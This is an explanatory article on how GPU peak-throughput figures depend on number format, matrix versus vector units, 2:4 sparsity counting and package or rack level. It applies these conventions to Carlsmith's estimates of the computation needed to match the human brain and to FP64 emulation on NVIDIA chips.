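# Precision and sparsity conventions in accelerator peak-throughput figures, and what they do to comparisons with the brain

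## What does a chip's peak figure count, and what does a brain estimate count?

The peak throughput of a computer chip is the number of arithmetic operations it would carry out each second if all its arithmetic circuits of one kind were busy every clock cycle. Chip makers publish such figures, usually several for one chip, and engineers use them to compare hardware. Since the 1980s, some writers on artificial intelligence, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have also compared them with their own estimates of how many operations per second would be enough to do what the human brain does, and concluded that hardware had caught up with the brain or soon would.

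*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), contains one of the most detailed estimates of this kind. For comparison, it lists two machines of the day. The V100, a graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA that cost about $10,000, is listed at about 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, is listed at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s. The two numbers almost certainly refer to different kinds of arithmetic, so their ratio of 4,000 doesn't compare the machines' speeds on equal terms. In the kind of arithmetic that applies to Fugaku's number, the ratio is above 50,000.

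### Operations, number formats and circuits

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. (Carlsmith also includes subtraction and division, which makes no difference to anything below.) FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

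Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate. Vendors count it as two operations, although the circuit does both in a single step.

A number format is the way a computer represents a number in bits. FP64, long used in scientific simulation, has 64 bits per number and keeps about sixteen decimal digits. BF16 has 16 bits and keeps two or three digits, which is enough for much of neural network computation. Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes a smaller circuit. Carlsmith cites counts of about 3,000 transistors for a digital 8-bit multiplication and over 20,000 for a 32-bit one. A designer can therefore fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area of silicon. On a specification sheet, however, each multiplication counts as one FLOP regardless of the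 format.

A chip's peak figure also depends on which circuit does the arithmetic. A GPU has vector units, which are general-purpose arithmetic circuits, and recent models also have matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. NVIDIA calls its matrix units Tensor Cores. For the H100, its 2022 data-centre GPU, NVIDIA lists 34 teraFLOP/s in FP64 on the vector units and 67 on the Tensor Cores, so the format alone does not identify which figure is meant.

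Moravec pointed out in 1988 that if computers were measured by additions per second, a few hundred dollars' worth of fast adders, useless for anything else, could beat a $10-million supercomputer. Open Philanthropy reproduces the passage in an endnote to Carlsmith's report. Tensor Cores are much more useful than such adders, but they don't speed up a program that contains no matrix multiplication.

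### Where the H100's 989 teraFLOP/s come from

A peak figure is the product of three design numbers: the number of units of one kind on the chip, the FLOP each unit completes per clock tick, and the number of ticks per second.

The H100 has 132 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, according to the slides that NVIDIA showed at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, with four Tensor Cores in each. That makes 528 Tensor Cores. In BF16 each completes 512 multiply-accumulates per tick, or 1,024 FLOP, and the clock runs at 1.83 GHz, which is 1.83 billion ticks per second:

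528 × 1,024 × 1.83×10^9 ≈ 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s, or 989 teraFLOP/s.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16, marked with an asterisk. This is twice the chip's peak rate without sparsity, because NVIDIA also counts the multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

The 989 figure is calculated, not measured by running a program. It is the rate the circuits could reach if data were always available and the clock never slowed down, and it depends on the clock speed chosen. For example, sources differ on the H100's vector peak in FP32, the 32-bit format. An online table of specifications, *H100 white paper*, lists 16,896 FP32 cores, a clock of 1.78 GHz and a peak of 60 teraFLOP/s, while NVIDIA's datasheet lists a peak of 67. With one multiply-accumulate per core per tick, 1.78 GHz gives 60 and 1.98 GHz gives 67, so the clock alone accounts for the difference. NVIDIA uses the same factors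 to explain why the H100 is three times as fast in FP64 and FP32 as its predecessor, the A100: each multiprocessor does twice the work per tick, there are more multiprocessors, and the clock is faster.

The peak figure does not account for memory bandwidth. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, or about 1.7 trillion BF16 numbers per second. To approach 989 teraFLOP/s, a program has to do about 600 FLOP with each number it fetches.

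### What Carlsmith counted

Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gives most weight to the one based on the brain's mechanisms, in which he estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the signals that neurons send each other. He counts spikes through synapses, each of which is the arrival of one nerve impulse at one connection between two neurons.

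10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low value of 1 FLOP is for a very simple model, in which each spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. The high value covers a more detailed model of the synapse's electrical conductance, which takes about 40 FLOP, and leaves room for other complications. Carlsmith's firing rates are lower than those of most earlier authors, who used 10, 100 or even 200 spikes per second. He doubts 100 but grants that the true average might be nearer 10, and a rate of 10 would change the range to 10^15 to 10^18. Counting time steps at each synapse instead of spikes would also raise the range.

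Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed to determine whether neurons fire, allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons. The low figure is for a simple threshold unit updated every 10 milliseconds. The high figure is for a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for a neuron's membrane voltage, computed in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that more detail than necessary. The total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His estimate for learning ranges from below 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

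Carlsmith says he did not analyse these areas independently, so their agreement should not be read as confirmation. He started with 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse, then considered what 10 to 100 times that amount would cover. He also does not add the three ranges together, which would give 3×10^13 to 3×10^17, because he thinks the inputs are too arbitrary for the factor of 3 to be meaningful.

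Carlsmith defines a FLOP more loosely than a datasheet does. He describes 1 FLOP as "one addition and/or multiply operation", while NVIDIA would count a multiplication with an addition as two. The difference is at most a factor of two, which hardly matters in a range four powers of ten wide. He also doesn't specify a number format for the FLOPs in these sums, which could matter much more because a chip's peak depends on the format.

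His overall judgement is that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the job requires more than 10^21. For one particular kind of model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, he spreads his probabilities over the minimum FLOP/s it would need:

| FLOP/s needed for a model of every neuron and synapse | Carlsmith's probability |
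|---|---|
| below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| above 10^21 | about 5% |

The first two rows add up to 45 per cent, so for this kind of model 10^15 has slightly less than even odds of being enough. "More likely than not" covers any way of doing the tasks, including ways that need much less computation than copying every synapse. He asks readers to treat all of these numbers as tentative and notes that neuroscientists have no consensus on them.

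Carlsmith also distinguishes a sufficient budget from an equivalent one. In the companion post *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only an old steel bridge to learn from. With some work, this person can find a number of bricks that is enough. The smallest number that would be enough is a separate question, and the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear meaning.

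The error that can come from counting low-level events is easiest to see on a machine whose capacity is known. An engineer who did not understand the V100 might count 1 FLOP per transistor per clock tick, much as one might count 1 FLOP per spike. With about 2×10^10 transistors and roughly 10^9 ticks per second, the estimate would be 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 that Carlsmith gives as the chip's actual capacity. He takes this as a reason to suspect that counts of synapses and spikes are too high, but adds that a count at the wrong level could also be too low.

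The estimate also makes the idealised assumption that there is enough memory and bandwidth to keep all the FLOP/s in use. This is a large assumption. On Carlsmith's figures, a V100 holds 3×10^10 bytes, so storing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at about one byte each would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. According to another endnote in Open Philanthropy's copy, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had nowhere to store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Chip peak figures also leave out memory, so they are comparable to brain estimates in this one respect.

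### The V100 and Fugaku in one format

Carlsmith doesn't name a number format when he compares the two machines, but their specifications leave little doubt about which formats his figures use. *H100 white paper* lists the V100 with 5,120 FP32 cores and 640 Tensor Cores, running at 1.53 GHz. At two FLOP per core per clock cycle, the FP32 cores reach 1.6×10^13 FLOP/s, less than a sixth of Carlsmith's 10^14. The Tensor Cores each complete 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, which gives 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s for the chip, and in the V100 they multiply only 16-bit floating-point numbers. So Carlsmith's figure for the V100 is the peak rate of its matrix units at 16-bit precision, rounded down. In the companion post, he writes that the chip performs "up to" this rate, which correctly identifies it as a peak.

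Fugaku's number, by contrast, was measured on a benchmark. Carlsmith's sources include the June 2020 edition of the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in which Fugaku came first with 4.155×10^17 FLOP/s. The organisers rank machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations, and they require 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic.

To restate the V100 in FP64 takes one more design number. The chip has one FP64 core for every two FP32 cores, 2,560 in all, and its Tensor Cores do not handle FP64:

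2,560 × 2 × 1.53×10^9 ≈ 7.8×10^12 FLOP/s.

That is a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak. Fugaku's FP64 peak in June 2020 was 5.1×10^17 FLOP/s, and its processors handle 16-bit numbers four times as fast as 64-bit ones, so both figures can also be restated in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Convention | V100 (FLOP/s) | Fugaku (FLOP/s) | Fugaku ÷ V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Carlsmith gives them: 16-bit peak, FP64 measured | 10^14 | 4×10^17 | 4,000 |
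| FP64 peak, FP64 measured | 7.8×10^12 | 4.2×10^17 | 53,000 |
| FP64 peak for both | 7.8×10^12 | 5.1×10^17 | 66,000 |
| 16-bit peak for both | 1.25×10^14 | 2.1×10^18 | 16,000 |

None of the rows in a single format comes near 4,000. The effect on price comparisons is just as large. On Carlsmith's figures, the V100 delivers 25 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Fugaku, but in FP64 it delivers only a little under twice as many. Fugaku's billion dollars also includes the cost of developing it.

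The choice of format also changes how the V100 compares with the brain. At 10^14 FLOP/s, one V100 is within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, and eight would reach his central estimate of 10^15, using the unrounded figure of 1.25×10^14 per chip. At 7.8×10^12, one V100 is just below the range, and it takes about 130 to reach 10^15. Fugaku is above the range in every row of the table.

The same mixture appears in an endnote to the summary that Open Philanthropy published, where Carlsmith adds NVIDIA's SuperPOD, a cluster of A100 chips, at 7×10^17 FLOP/s "of AI performance", and "the A100, for ~$200,000" at 5×10^15. The second figure cannot be for a single chip, because one A100 peaks at about 3.1×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The price and the rate both fit NVIDIA's DGX A100, a computer with eight A100s, if the rate also counts the operations on zeros that the chips skip. On the same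 basis, the SuperPOD's figure fits 140 of these computers. That figure would make the SuperPOD 1.7 times as fast as Fugaku. In FP64, however, an A100 peaks at 19.5 teraFLOP/s, so the cluster's 1,120 chips come to 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s, about a nineteenth of Fugaku's Linpack result.

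## Why does one chip have peak figures that differ a hundredfold or more?

NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's peak as 34 teraFLOP/s in FP64 on its vector units and 3,958 teraFLOP/s in FP8 on its Tensor Cores, a ratio of 116. Half of the larger figure comes from counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without those multiplications, the ratio is 58. On NVIDIA's later chips, the ratio exceeds 100 even when skipped multiplications aren't counted, and on one of them it exceeds 10,000.

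A chip's peak figures differ this much largely because they are for different number formats, and because some are for its vector units and others for its matrix units. The difference between units is easy to mistake for an effect of precision. NVIDIA has also removed most of the circuits for certain formats from its newest chips, which lowers the peak figures for those formats.

### What each format keeps of the number 0.3

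A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, some exponent bits and some fraction bits. Its value is ±1.fraction × 2^exponent, and because the leading 1 is nearly always there, the computer doesn't store it. The exponent bits determine how large and how small a number can get. The fraction bits determine how many values the format can represent between one power of two and the next, and therefore how large the rounding error is.

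The number 0.3 equals 1.2 × 2^-2, and 1.2 has no finite binary expansion, so every binary format has to round it. In a format with three fraction bits, the values near 1.2 are one eighth apart, and the two nearest are 1.125 and 1.25. Because 1.25 is closer, the format stores 0.3 as 1.25 × 2^-2, or 0.3125.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | 0.3 becomes | Relative error |
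|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1, 11, 52 | 1.8×10^308 | 0.29999999999999999 | 4×10^-17 |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4×10^38 | 0.30000001 | 4×10^-8 |
| TF32 | 1, 8, 10 | 3.4×10^38 | 0.30005 | 0.016% |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.30005 | 0.016% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4×10^38 | 0.3008 | 0.26% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.3125 | 4.2% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.3125 | 4.2% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 67% |

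TF32 has a misleading name. A TF32 number takes up 32 bits in memory, the same as FP32, but the Tensor Core multiplies with only 19 of them (the sign, eight exponent bits and ten fraction bits). It therefore has the range of FP32 and the rounding error of FP16.

INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and has no exponent, so a program needs a separate scale factor to represent fractions. With a factor of 0.01, for example, it stores 0.3 as 30.

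The format on a datasheet is the format of the numbers being multiplied. The running sum of their products usually has more bits, because adding thousands of products in a narrow format would soon lose the small ones. NVIDIA's first Tensor Cores, in the V100, multiply FP16 numbers and can add the products in FP32. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) cites measurements indicating that the H100 generation adds FP8 products with about 13 fraction bits, more than FP16 has and fewer than FP32. So half of the operations in an "FP8" peak are additions at a higher precision than FP8.

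### Four bits and a shared scale

FP4 has sixteen bit patterns, but two of them are zero (positive and negative), so it can represent only fifteen different values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Any number between −0.25 and 0.25 rounds to zero, and many of the numbers in a neural network are that small, so chips use FP4 with a scale factor shared by a block of neighbouring numbers.

In NVIDIA's four-bit format, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares an FP8 scale factor, and the whole array shares another in FP32 (Lynskey, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, online presentations). In the open standard MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor that must be a power of two. Including the block scale factors, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 takes 4.25.

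Suppose the largest number in an NVFP4 block is 0.9 and the factor for the whole array is 1. The largest FP4 value is 6, so the block's factor should be 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15, which FP8 rounds to 0.15625. To store 0.3, the program divides it by this factor, gets 1.92, and rounds to the FP4 value 2. Multiplying back gives 0.3125, the same as storing 0.3 in FP8. But 0.03 in the same block becomes 0.19 when divided by the factor, and FP4 rounds that to zero. A number's error in NVFP4 therefore depends on the other numbers in its block, whereas in the other formats it depends only on the number itself.

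Low-precision arithmetic is accurate enough for much work on neural networks. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that the company's entries using NVFP4, a 4-bit format, met the accuracy requirements of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, on every language-model test in the training suite.

### Why fewer bits give more operations

Long multiplication of two n-digit binary numbers requires n × n one-digit products. A circuit that does it in one step needs an element for each product, so its size grows roughly with the square of n. For floating-point numbers, n is the number of fraction bits plus one for the leading 1, which is not stored. FP64 therefore needs 53² = 2,809 one-digit products, FP32 needs 576, FP16 and TF32 need 121, BF16 needs 64, the E4M3 version of FP8 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4.

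The rule is only rough. Carlsmith cites transistor counts for 8-bit and 32-bit multiplications that differ by a factor of about 7, whereas scaling with the square of the bit width would give a factor of 16. A floating-point unit also adds exponents and lines up the products before summing them.

The H100 is twice as fast in FP16 as in TF32, even though both formats multiply 11-digit binary numbers, so the size of the multiplier can't be all that matters. The difference probably comes from moving data. A TF32 number occupies 32 bits in the chip's registers and on its wires, so the wires can bring the Tensor Core only half as many TF32 numbers as FP16 numbers in the same time. The H100's dense rates fit this explanation, as they double each time the stored width halves, from 495 teraFLOP/s in TF32 to 989 in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8.

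In Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, each streaming multiprocessor completes 4,096 multiply-accumulates per clock tick in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4 (Tirumala and Wong 2024, NVIDIA's Hot Chips slides). It also completes 8,192 in FP6, a six-bit format, so going from eight bits to six saves storage without making the arithmetic faster.

Narrow formats also let a chip read more numbers per second from main memory. The H100 can read FP8 numbers eight times as fast as FP64 numbers. Building arithmetic units would make little sense if memory could never supply numbers fast enough to keep them in use.

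### Matrix units against vector units

A core in a vector unit reads two factors and a running sum for every multiply-accumulate, then writes the new sum back. A Tensor Core in the V100 multiplies one 4 × 4 block of numbers by another in every clock cycle. This takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-accumulates but only 32 factors, because the Tensor Core uses each factor four times. Vector cores that fetched the factors separately would have to read 128. A matrix unit like this also needs one instruction where vector cores need many, so the designer can devote more of the silicon to multipliers. Tensor Cores help only with matrix multiplication because the saving depends on reusing numbers in this pattern.

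The H100's Tensor Cores are twice as fast as its vector units in FP64, which is the cleanest comparison because both use the same precision. The H100 has no FP32 matrix units, so the nearest comparison for FP32 uses the Tensor Cores' TF32 figure.

The whole step from the slowest dense figure to the fastest can then be split up as follows.

| Step on the H100 | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
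| FP64 to FP32, both on vector units | 34 | 67 | 2 |
| FP32 on vector units to TF32 on Tensor Cores | 67 | 495 | 7.4 |
| TF32 to FP8, both on Tensor Cores | 495 | 1,979 | 4 |

Peak throughput is about 30 times higher for dense FP8 than for FP32 on the vector units. Between two matrix formats, TF32 and FP8, the gain is only 4, so attributing the full factor of 30 to using a quarter of the bits overstates that effect about sevenfold. The rest of the gain comes from the step between FP32 on the vector units and TF32 on the matrix units, but this isn't purely an effect of the matrix units. TF32 has 13 fewer fraction bits than FP32, so its multiplier needs about a fifth as many one-bit products. The effects of the matrix units and the shorter fraction can't be separated using the datasheet.

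### Dense peaks of six GPUs

The table below gives one GPU's peak throughput in teraFLOP/s (teraOP/s for INT8). The figures exclude multiplications by zero that the GPU skips. A dash means the GPU has no matrix unit for that format.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, vector | 7.8 | 9.7 | 34 | 40 | 1.4 | 33 |
| FP64, matrix | – | 19.5 | 67 | 40 | 1.4 | – |
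| FP32, vector | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 80 | about 80 | 130 |
| TF32 | – | 156 | 495 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| FP16 | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| INT8 | – | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 167 | 250 |
| FP8 | – | – | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | – | – | – | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Fastest floating-point rate ÷ FP64 vector rate | 16 | 32 | 58 | 250 | 10,800 | 1,060 |

BF16 runs at the FP16 rate on every GPU in the table except the V100, whose Tensor Cores don't support it. The V100 column is calculated from the core counts and clock speed in the previous section. Most of the A100 column comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. The B200 column comes from NVIDIA's October 2025 Blackwell datasheet. The Rubin column comes from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, and NVIDIA labels those figures preliminary.

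The figures for Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 revision of Blackwell, are NVIDIA's figures for a rack of 72 GPUs divided by 72. NVIDIA's page no longer has the footnotes identifying which figures include sparsity, but a reseller's copy, OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, still does. According to those footnotes, the Tensor Core figures are sparse unless the table says otherwise. Dividing the rack's 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 by 72 therefore gives a sparse figure of 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which is twice the dense figure.

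The last row shows how fast the range has widened. Between the V100 and the B200, the FP64 vector rate grew fivefold while the fastest matrix rate grew eightyfold, partly because each generation after the A100 added a narrower format. On Blackwell Ultra, a comparison with the brain depends heavily on the format. Reaching Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s takes ten racks of 72 GPUs in FP64 but only a fifteenth of one GPU in dense FP4.

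The rate also doesn't always rise as the numbers get narrower. INT8 and FP8 have the same width and run at the same speed on the B200, but on Blackwell Ultra INT8 is 30 times slower than FP8 and even slower than TF32, a wider format. NVIDIA reduced the number of INT8 and FP64 units on that chip, and Rubin has hardly more INT8 units. A peak figure therefore depends on how much silicon the maker gave to a format as well as on how much hardware each operation in that format needs.

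Datasheets also omit some rates. Mazumder and colleagues note that NVIDIA lists no INT4 rate for Blackwell, whose 4-bit integer instruction runs at the 8-bit speed, and that AMD's MI355X datasheet lists the same rate for INT4 as for INT8. For the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, NVIDIA publishes no FP64 or INT8 rate and no dense rate for the narrow formats. NVIDIA's newer product page for Rubin omits the INT8 rate, which is weak on that chip.

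AMD has kept more FP64 hardware than Nvidia. A post in the developer-forum thread *Nvidia and fp64?* lists AMD's MI300X at 81.7 teraFLOP/s on vector units and 163.4 on matrix units, both about 2.4 times the H100's figures. But a forum post is weak evidence for a specification. Mazumder and colleagues also report that FP64 throughput has fallen on recent AMD GPUs too.

### Dies, packages, boards and racks

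A "GPU" in the table is a package, the part that goes on a circuit board. The V100, A100 and H100 packages each have one processor die (a single piece of silicon). The B200 has two, which NVIDIA describes as "a unified single GPU". Rubin also has two, with 896 Tensor Cores in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. The B200's peak BF16 throughput is 2.5 times the H100's, but only about 1.26 times as high per die.

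NVIDIA also sells a board with two GPUs and a CPU, which it calls a Superchip, and a rack with 72 GPUs. It publishes totals for both, often in neighbouring columns. For Rubin it adds a whole site with a power supply of 100 megawatts. The totals in dense BF16 are:

| Unit | GPUs | B200 generation (petaFLOP/s) | Rubin (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | half | 1.25 | 2 |
| GPU package | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
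| Superchip board | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Rack | 72 | 180 | 288 |
| 100-megawatt site | 40,000 | – | 160,000 |

"GB200" can mean the Superchip, which has a peak of 20 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4, one of its two GPUs, which has a peak of 10, or, loosely, the whole rack, which has a peak of 720. Counting sparsity doubles each figure. A single GPU's peak also depends on the system it is in. In the GB200 rack, the GPU may draw up to 1,200 watts and reaches 10 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4. In the eight-GPU HGX B200 server, it is limited to 1,000 watts and reaches 9. The table of six GPUs uses the rack figures.

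Secondary sources add small differences. Lockwood's online reference notes on such hardware list 45 teraFLOP/s in FP64 for the rack version, while NVIDIA's October 2025 datasheet lists 40. An error of this size hardly matters in a comparison with a brain estimate that spans four orders of magnitude, but mistaking a rack's figure for a chip's does matter.

NVIDIA calls the GB200 rack "an exascale computer in a single rack". Exascale means 10^18 operations per second, and people who build supercomputers normally mean FP64 operations. The rack passes 10^18 only in FP4, and only when the count includes operations skipped because of zeros. Its peak is 7.2×10^17 in dense FP4 and 2.9×10^15 in FP64. The FP64 figure is less than a hundredth of what Fugaku achieved on Linpack in 2020.

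### The cut in FP64

For a long time, each new NVIDIA data-centre GPU was faster in FP64 than the one before, but this ended with Blackwell. The best FP64 rate fell from 67 teraFLOP/s on the H100's Tensor Cores to 40 on the B200, and then to 1.4 on Blackwell Ultra. For the B300, the version of Blackwell Ultra used in eight-GPU servers, Lockwood lists 1.2 teraFLOP/s, against 37 for the B200. A full rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs peaks at 100 teraFLOP/s in FP64, about as much as one and a half H100s.

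With Rubin the vector rate returns to 33 teraFLOP/s, about what the H100 had four years earlier. In a January 2026 post on the Rubin platform, NVIDIA explains why it went no higher. Simulation programs that don't consist mainly of matrix multiplication tend to be limited by how fast they get data, so a GPU needs only enough FP64 units to keep up with its memory. At the 19.2 terabytes per second listed on NVIDIA's current product page, Rubin can do about 14 FLOP for each FP64 number it reads from main memory. (The June datasheet listed 22 terabytes per second, which would give 12 FLOP.) That seems reasonable for many simulations. Blackwell Ultra has too little FP64 throughput by the same standard, because it can do only 1.4 FLOP per number, less than one multiply-accumulate.

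For programs that do consist of matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's answer is to produce FP64 results with units that can't multiply FP64 numbers.

### FP64 results from eight-bit multiplications

Mazumder and colleagues describe one way of doing this, called Ozaki scheme II after one of its inventors. It replaces multiplication of large numbers with multiplication of small remainders. For example, to calculate 17 × 23, the method first divides each number by 7, 11 and 13. The remainders are 3, 6 and 4 for 17, and 2, 1 and 10 for 23. Multiplying them pairwise and taking remainders again gives 6, 6 and 1. The only whole number from 0 to 1,000 with these remainders is 391, which is the correct product. The remainders identify a single number in this range because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 and no two of the divisors have a common factor greater than 1.

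For two FP64 matrices the procedure is:

1. Scale every row of the first matrix and every column of the second by a power of two so that all entries are below 2^53 in size, then cut off what remains after the binary point. All entries are now whole numbers.
2. Choose sixteen divisors of at most 256, no two with a common factor, and compute the remainder of every entry for each divisor. Each remainder fits in eight bits.
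3. For each divisor, multiply the two matrices of remainders on the INT8 units. This takes sixteen INT8 matrix multiplications, with exact sums.
4. Reconstruct every entry of the true product from its sixteen remainders, undo the scaling and round once to FP64.

The same job takes 30 multiplications with FP8 and 59 with FP4, at least for matrices with an inner dimension of 16,384. The narrow floating-point formats can represent only short runs of consecutive whole numbers, so either the divisors must be smaller or the remainders must be split. The FP8 version uses twenty divisors. Fifteen take one multiplication each, and the other five, whose remainders are split in two, take three each.

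Even 59 multiplications can be faster than using the FP64 units if the narrow units are fast enough. On a B300, Mazumder and colleagues measured the FP4 version at up to 83 times the chip's own FP64 rate. That FP64 rate is so low, though, that the result is between 75 and 100 teraFLOP/s, not far above the rated speed of an H100's real FP64 units. The INT8 version needs the fewest multiplications but is slow on this chip because NVIDIA cut back the INT8 units too.

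NVIDIA added an earlier variant to its own standard library for matrix arithmetic, cuBLAS, with version 13.0 Update 2 of its CUDA software. This variant splits each number into slices and multiplies the slices with each other, so the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of slices. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, which describes a project to test the library, mentions speed-ups of up to 13.2 times on FP64 matrix multiplication. The project is looking for hidden drawbacks, such as extra memory use, and for data on which the method slows down.

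The results aren't always as accurate as those of FP64 hardware. Step 1 keeps 53 bits of the largest entry in a row, so an entry 10^10 times smaller keeps only about 20 bits, or six decimal digits, where FP64 hardware would keep sixteen digits. More multiplications can restore the lost precision. If the entries within each row and column span a factor of 2^16, the FP4 version needs 78 multiplications instead of 59, and for a factor of 2^64 it needs 134. The steps before and after the multiplications take about half of the total time on a B200 for matrices of 8,192 by 8,192.

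The Rubin datasheet lists 200 teraFLOP/s per GPU for "FP64 DGEMM" (FP64 matrix multiplication), 400 for the two-GPU board and 14,400 for the rack. According to a footnote, all three figures rely on emulation. So do the 150 teraFLOP/s that a table in NVIDIA's January post gives for FP64 matrix arithmetic on Blackwell, and the FP32 matrix rates of 227 for Blackwell and 400 for Rubin. The same table lists an FP64 matrix rate of 67 for the H100, which runs in hardware. A reader who misses the asterisks sees FP64 matrix performance triple from the H100 to Rubin, although Rubin has no FP64 matrix units and its FP64 vector units are slightly slower than the H100's.

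An emulated FP64 figure counts the FP64 operations the user gets, not the many low-precision operations the chip performs to produce each one. This count is sensible for a program that multiplies large matrices. But emulation doesn't speed up a program that steps the voltage equations of individual neurons forward in FP64, so that program's ceiling on Rubin is 33 teraFLOP/s.

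## What does "with sparsity" add to a peak figure?

"With sparsity" on a specification sheet means that the peak figure includes the multiplications by zero that the chip skips. For most of NVIDIA's matrix formats, this doubles the figure. The doubled figure applies only when at least half the entries in one matrix are zero, in a pattern the chip can use.

### Eight weights, four multiplications

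Skipping zeros saves a chip time only if the hardware can locate them. When zeros fall at random, some rows need more multiplications than others, and parts of the matrix unit sit idle. To address this, NVIDIA introduced 2:4 structured sparsity with the A100 in 2020. It requires at least two of every four neighbouring values to be zero, so each group of four needs at most two multiplications.

Take a row of eight weights from a trained network and the eight inputs it multiplies:

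| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Weight after pruning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

1. In each group of four, a program sets the two weights closest to zero to exactly zero. This is called pruning.
2. It stores the four remaining weights and the position of each within its group. A position takes two bits, so in BF16 the row shrinks from 128 bits to 72.
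3. The Tensor Core uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs, which are 2, 1, 2 and 1.
4. It calculates 0.9×2 − 0.7×1 + 0.6×2 − 0.5×1 = 1.8, using four multiply-accumulates. With all eight weights the result would have been 1.7.
5. NVIDIA counts eight multiply-accumulates, or 16 operations, because a full row of this length would have needed them. The chip has done 8 operations.

The H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16 is this count applied to the whole chip.

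Each group of four weights must contain at least two zeros. A row of eight weights with three non-zero weights in one group and one in the other is half zeros but doesn't qualify. A row with seven zeros qualifies but runs no faster than one with four, so the speedup never exceeds a factor of two. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the paper that introduced the scheme, claims the doubling only for matrix multiplications and similar operations in which the first matrix has the 2:4 pattern.

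### What the makers print

On its H100 datasheet, NVIDIA puts an asterisk on the five Tensor Core rows from TF32 to INT8. The footnote reads "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." The FP64 and FP32 rows, including the one for FP64 on the Tensor Cores, have no asterisk. Dividing a figure with an asterisk by one without therefore introduces a factor of two that comes from sparsity rather than the number format.

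NVIDIA's convention has varied since. It advertises the DGX Spark, a desktop computer with the small GB10 chip, at 1 petaFLOP/s. According to a reply in the developer-forum thread *1PFLOP*, this figure is for NVFP4 with sparsity. On the current Rubin page, NVIDIA labels NVFP4 inference a "Sparse specification" and all the other Tensor Core rows dense.

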